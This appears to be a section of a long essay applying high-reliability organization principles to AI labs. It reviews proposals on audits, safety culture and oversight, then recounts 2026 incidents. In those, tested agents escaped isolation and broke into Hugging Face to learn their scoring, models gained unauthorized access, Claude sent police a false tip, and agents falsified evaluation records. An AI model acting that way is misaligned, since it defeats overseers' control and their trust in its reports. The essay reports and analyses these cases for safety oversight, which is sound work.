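The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with EU law on AI, calls for them to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and report concerns without retaliation. These provisions are closer to the reporting culture and just culture that Weick and Sutcliffe took from James Reason than to any of the five principles.

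In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine whole companies. An auditor who tests only one model can misjudge the company, which may run a riskier version internally, change the settings after the test, or protect its public product well while leaving the model itself easy to steal. So auditors would also look at computing hardware and governance, including how the company makes decisions and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners.

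Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system, reading selected documents and interviewing key staff. At the next, they work for at least several months, read release checklists and records of escalated concerns, and interview people across the company to compare how it makes decisions with what its policies say. That comparison is what Weick and Sutcliffe call sensitivity to operations, though the proposal doesn't use the term. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. The top two, meant to detect deliberate deception, still needed new techniques. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no established precedent for assessing the risk culture of an AI company.

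The audits in *Managing the Unexpected* are questionnaires for an organization's own staff, but Brundage and colleagues distrust companies' assessments of themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. It crashed twice, killing 346 people, and Boeing had certified 96 percent of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

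Brundage and colleagues also take up preoccupation with failure by asking companies to treat near misses as early warnings. They mention high reliability by name in a footnote, as the highest level on a consultancy's scale of safety cultures. They say less about deference to expertise, though it may matter most after an audit, when managers decide whether to act on the experts' findings.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies high-reliability principles to research papers. It proposes a code of eight principles for making safety claims, because a company may rely on a published claim when it decides to release a system. Authors would report failures as well as successes, keep a register of what they do not know, and let at least one independent team try to break any major result.

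Navaie cites the 2015 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* and connects preoccupation with failure to routine adversarial review, and reluctance to simplify to the register of unknowns. Navaie turns commitment to resilience and deference to expertise into a readiness to adapt to surprises and bring in outside experts. Sensitivity to operations is missing, perhaps because the code applies to what researchers write down, not to how they work. The scoring guide also largely omits deference to expertise. Under the principle meant to include it, papers are scored instead on whether they explain which decisions their results can support.

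Navaie's evidence that the field needs such a code is thin. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited independent verification of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. A separate review scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages contradict this. Two of the four groups averaged 1, meaning partial compliance, and another averaged 0.75. Only full reporting and the register of unknowns scored zero throughout. Navaie concedes that a lab adopting the code alone would take on burdens its competitors avoid, and so looks to journals, funders and regulators to require it.

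*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) is addressed mainly to organizations that deploy AI. It cites Weick and Sutcliffe alongside Reason and Leveson but doesn't name any of the five principles. Its aim of keeping errors visible and recoverable matches two of them, preoccupation with failure and commitment to resilience. The paper recommends that organizations make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them, and turn the reports into new tests and changed procedures.

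Kasneci and Kasneci are especially worried about "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally approves an AI system's output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject it. A high approval rate could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors in the workflow and counting how many the reviewers catch. The organization then knows how many planted errors there were to find, whereas the hospitals could count only the errors that staff reported. AI labs could use this method to test their own safety reviews.

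*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes from Weick a broader list of HRO traits, which includes redundancy and only "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning". Neither is one of the five principles, so a lab could follow all five and still learn mainly from failures after release. Redundancy can also create risk, as the bomber at Thule showed.

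## Objections to carrying the principles over to AI labs

Critics doubt that the habits of carrier crews and air traffic controllers would carry over to AI labs. Crews and controllers repeat the same operations every day and usually learn within minutes whether they made a mistake. AI developers race one another to build systems that nobody has run before.

### New systems and hidden failures

Flaws are harder to see in an AI system than on an aircraft carrier, where everyone on deck can see a plane miss the cables. A flaw in an AI system can stay hidden until long after training, and even then developers may not be able to tell it from normal behavior. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), admit that this weakens their comparison between AI labs and NASA. An engineer can remove a seal from a rocket and measure its erosion, but nobody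 can measure most of the properties that make an AI system dangerous that directly.

One critic of the proposals would rather AI labs copied the companies that design computer chips and self-driving cars. Like AI labs, these companies make something new each time, and a chip project with too many bugs can lose billions of dollars. Many of them split the work between a design team and a verification team. The verification team, often the larger of the two, tries to find as many important bugs as it can each day. It also keeps a test plan and a safety case up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Senior managers, including the chief executive, review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait, or release a reduced version, such as a self-driving car that might at first run only in certain districts,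 in good weather and at quiet times of day.

This is more concrete than advice to be preoccupied with failure, because it makes particular people responsible for finding failures and gives them the staff to do it. But a bad chip usually loses money rather than lives, and the record of self-driving cars is mixed. Kroll and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in 2018 after its software failed to recognize the danger. The company relied on a driver to take over, although people who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. Verification also works best when tests resemble real use, and Barkett and colleagues point out that AI evaluators cannot yet confirm that whatever makes a system behave well in tests will still do so after release.

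AI companies already have a version of the staged approach, called iterative deployment, in which they release systems in steps and improve the safeguards as problems appear. Barkett and colleagues would allow each step only with positive evidence that it is safe. They argue that a company repeats NASA's mistake if it takes the next step by default unless someone proves it dangerous.

The best reply to the whole objection is that labs have operations as well as designs. Training runs and tests go on day and night, and someone on call has to decide whether an odd reading justifies stopping one. The overnight run that trained OpenAI's model to write offensive text was an operational failure. Kroll and colleagues add that surprising behavior is not unique to AI. A badly formatted update to a security program once forced computers around the world to restart, disrupting transport and finance.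 So a lab could reasonably use verification teams for its designs and the five principles for its operations.

### Competition and regulation

An accident at an airline or a nuclear plant can stop the whole business, so managers have a strong reason to prevent one. David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *Safety culture for AI is important* that AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit in this way and lack much else that sustains a safety culture. People pay attention to risks they face themselves, but most risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Safety cultures also grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which address known dangers. The AI field took its habits from universities, where few researchers worry about the risks of their work, and from startups that want to move fast.

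Manheim still thinks a safety culture is worth building. He expects that without one, rules and audits will turn into box-ticking, as they did when car companies cheated on emissions tests. He suggests that labs make up for the missing routines with risk analysis, adversarial testing and audits.

The usual reply is that regulation can create such a culture. On this view, when a company has a highly developed approach to risk, regulation is nearly always the cause, because fines and public embarrassment give managers a reason to care. Many regulated manufacturers employ quality engineers who check every change against the rules and can block it. An AI company could hire such engineers now, but they would need a workable set of rules to apply.

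Manheim's example is Three Mile Island, after which public pressure brought significant reforms to the nuclear industry. A reader objected that Chernobyl and Fukushima came later and were much worse, but those plants were in the Soviet Union and Japan, so they are weak evidence against the reforms. It is more worrying that the pressure came only after a reactor had partly melted.

Regulation of AI labs has begun. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the highest level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that the promise is voluntary but that EU law now requires leading labs to have such a policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, which explains how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU. In September it called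 for mandatory national safety requirements, and in October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to change incentives so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. By asking for this, OpenAI has conceded much of the objection. Barkett and colleagues would warn that the labs with the most to gain from lenient standards also have the most influence over them.

### Who counts as an expert

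Deference to expertise requires that someone has the expertise. An aircraft carrier usually has a veteran who has seen the problem before, but no one has years of experience with an AI system that is a few weeks old. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to judge these systems mainly by building them, so most of the knowledge is inside the labs. Deferring to the experts may then mean deferring to people whose careers depend on continuing development.

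The experts also disagree about what the danger is. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend high-reliability practices because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Kroll and colleagues recommend many of the same practices but reject that fear as speculation that distracts from harm in systems people already use. A manager who wanted to defer to both groups would not know which warnings to act on first.

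Weick and Sutcliffe have a partial answer. They distinguish expertise from reputation, and they count attentiveness and credibility as part of expertise, along with knowledge of the subject. They also expect experts to hand over a problem when they reach their limits. An engineer who has spent the night reading the logs of a training run knows more about that run than a famous researcher who hasn't. This kind of expertise helps people judge whether something odd is happening, but it helps much less in judging whether the next generation of systems will be safe to train.

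A lab needs a rule for what to do while experts disagree about a release. A sailor who stops flight operations on an aircraft carrier doesn't have to be right. Barkett and colleagues propose something similar for labs, where a safety objection would go on record, get a written answer, and reach people outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. They also want the power to halt a release to be separate from the power to approve it. These measures would let a lab wait without first settling the disagreement.

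### Completing every process and still failing

Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. Companies easily end up with symbolic compliance, in which people carry out the steps of risk management for their own sake without reducing the risk. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

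Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. In experiments, a team member who plays devil's advocate has little effect if the others know the dissent is an exercise. This complicates Kroll and colleagues' proposal that companies reward curmudgeons. They accept that such people achieve little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions.

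Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process in good faith and still drift toward disaster. They build on Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance and list four causes of this drift. People under pressure to produce come to see safety work as an obstacle. People also take past success as proof of safety. The division of labor keeps warnings from those who could act on them. Outside overseers grow too close to the company.

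The space shuttle Challenger is their main example of the first two. Engineers had openly recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in the cold the next morning. By then, the burden was on them to show that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing the seven people aboard. The managers who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely thought it was safe. Kroll and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from the same night, which is that NASA let people dissent but had not agreed beforehand which concerns would be decisive, so the dissenters had to win the argument again each time.

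Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how oversight fails. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing modified an old design instead of starting afresh. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so engineers added software that pushed the nose down in rare situations. They later gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, and they judged each change acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification to Boeing, and its managers overruled agency engineers who objected. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing offered the system's good record on a military tanker as evidence, although the 737 version worked differently and Boeing had not told pilots about key differences.

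Barkett and colleagues think AI labs are in Boeing's position, because the labs write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. The paper shows that this kind of drift can happen, but not that it usually does, because it covers only well-documented disasters. This is the Berkeley group's selection problem in reverse, since organizations with good records may have had the same pressures and the same cozy regulators. Barkett and colleagues also admit that resignations by safety researchers and rewritten policies at AI labs could be signs of either drift or learning. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether a lab revises its policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors.

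Defenders of the principles can accept most of this. Weick and Sutcliffe warned against using them as a checklist. Kroll and colleagues report that some team training improves safety substantially by helping junior people overrule senior ones.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was being scored.

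Weak signals had appeared weeks earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later accepted that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of these signals. Perrow's objection about hindsight has less force than usual here because people at OpenAI had noticed the signals and considered stopping, which makes the failure look more like Washington Mutual's than Three Mile Island's.

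OpenAI and Anthropic then changed a lot. Any match between their measures and the five principles is an outsider's interpretation, and a resemblance is not evidence that the book influenced either company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. The monitoring now covers far more, and uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. This wider monitoring resembles sensitivity to operations. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This is close to the sailor's authority on the flight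 deck, and it gives staff a default when they can't agree. Under such a rule, the staff on call in June would have been expected to pause unless they could establish that the alarm was false.

The pause is also some evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI had evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest risk level in its policy for cyberattacks. It held back much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Two pauses in two months suggest that the company was willing to stop and that its first repairs had not been enough.

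OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, says that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major frontier training run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases come from safety engineering and don't correspond to any of the five principles, although writing one might make people more reluctant to simplify. In October, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026), the company disconnected its most advanced training from the internet. The November document adds a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A quick stop limits the damage from errors that get through, as commitment to resilience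 requires. But both measures owe more to Leveson's approach, since engineers loosened the coupling instead of relying on attentive staff.

Anthropic's practice most clearly resembles preoccupation with failure. In July it searched about 141,000 records of its model Claude at work and reported three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. In August it found a fourth case in records the first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases that were as serious. The fourth case had gone unnoticed since January, which supports the objection that failures at AI labs can stay hidden. Anthropic also showed some reluctance to simplify, since its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both lax operational security and the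 model's own behavior.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on US government websites. Anthropic judged their effects minimal and said it would publish such reports more often, which fits a reporting culture. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic and the police can both be right, because the tip did little harm but a company that took two months to detect and report it could be just as slow with the next error.

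Most of these changes count as learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because they followed safety findings rather than a competitor's release. But they also followed actual break-ins, when the signals were no longer weak. One of METR's investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Learning from near misses also depends on honest records, and AI differs from every system the Berkeley group studied because it can hide its own faults. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

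Outsiders could check what the labs have learned, but so far they have worked on the labs' terms. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Barkett and colleagues would model an independent investigative body on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently and publishes its findings in full. METR's investigators, by contrast, acknowledged that while drafting their report they had kept in mind that it might discourage other companies from inviting them in.
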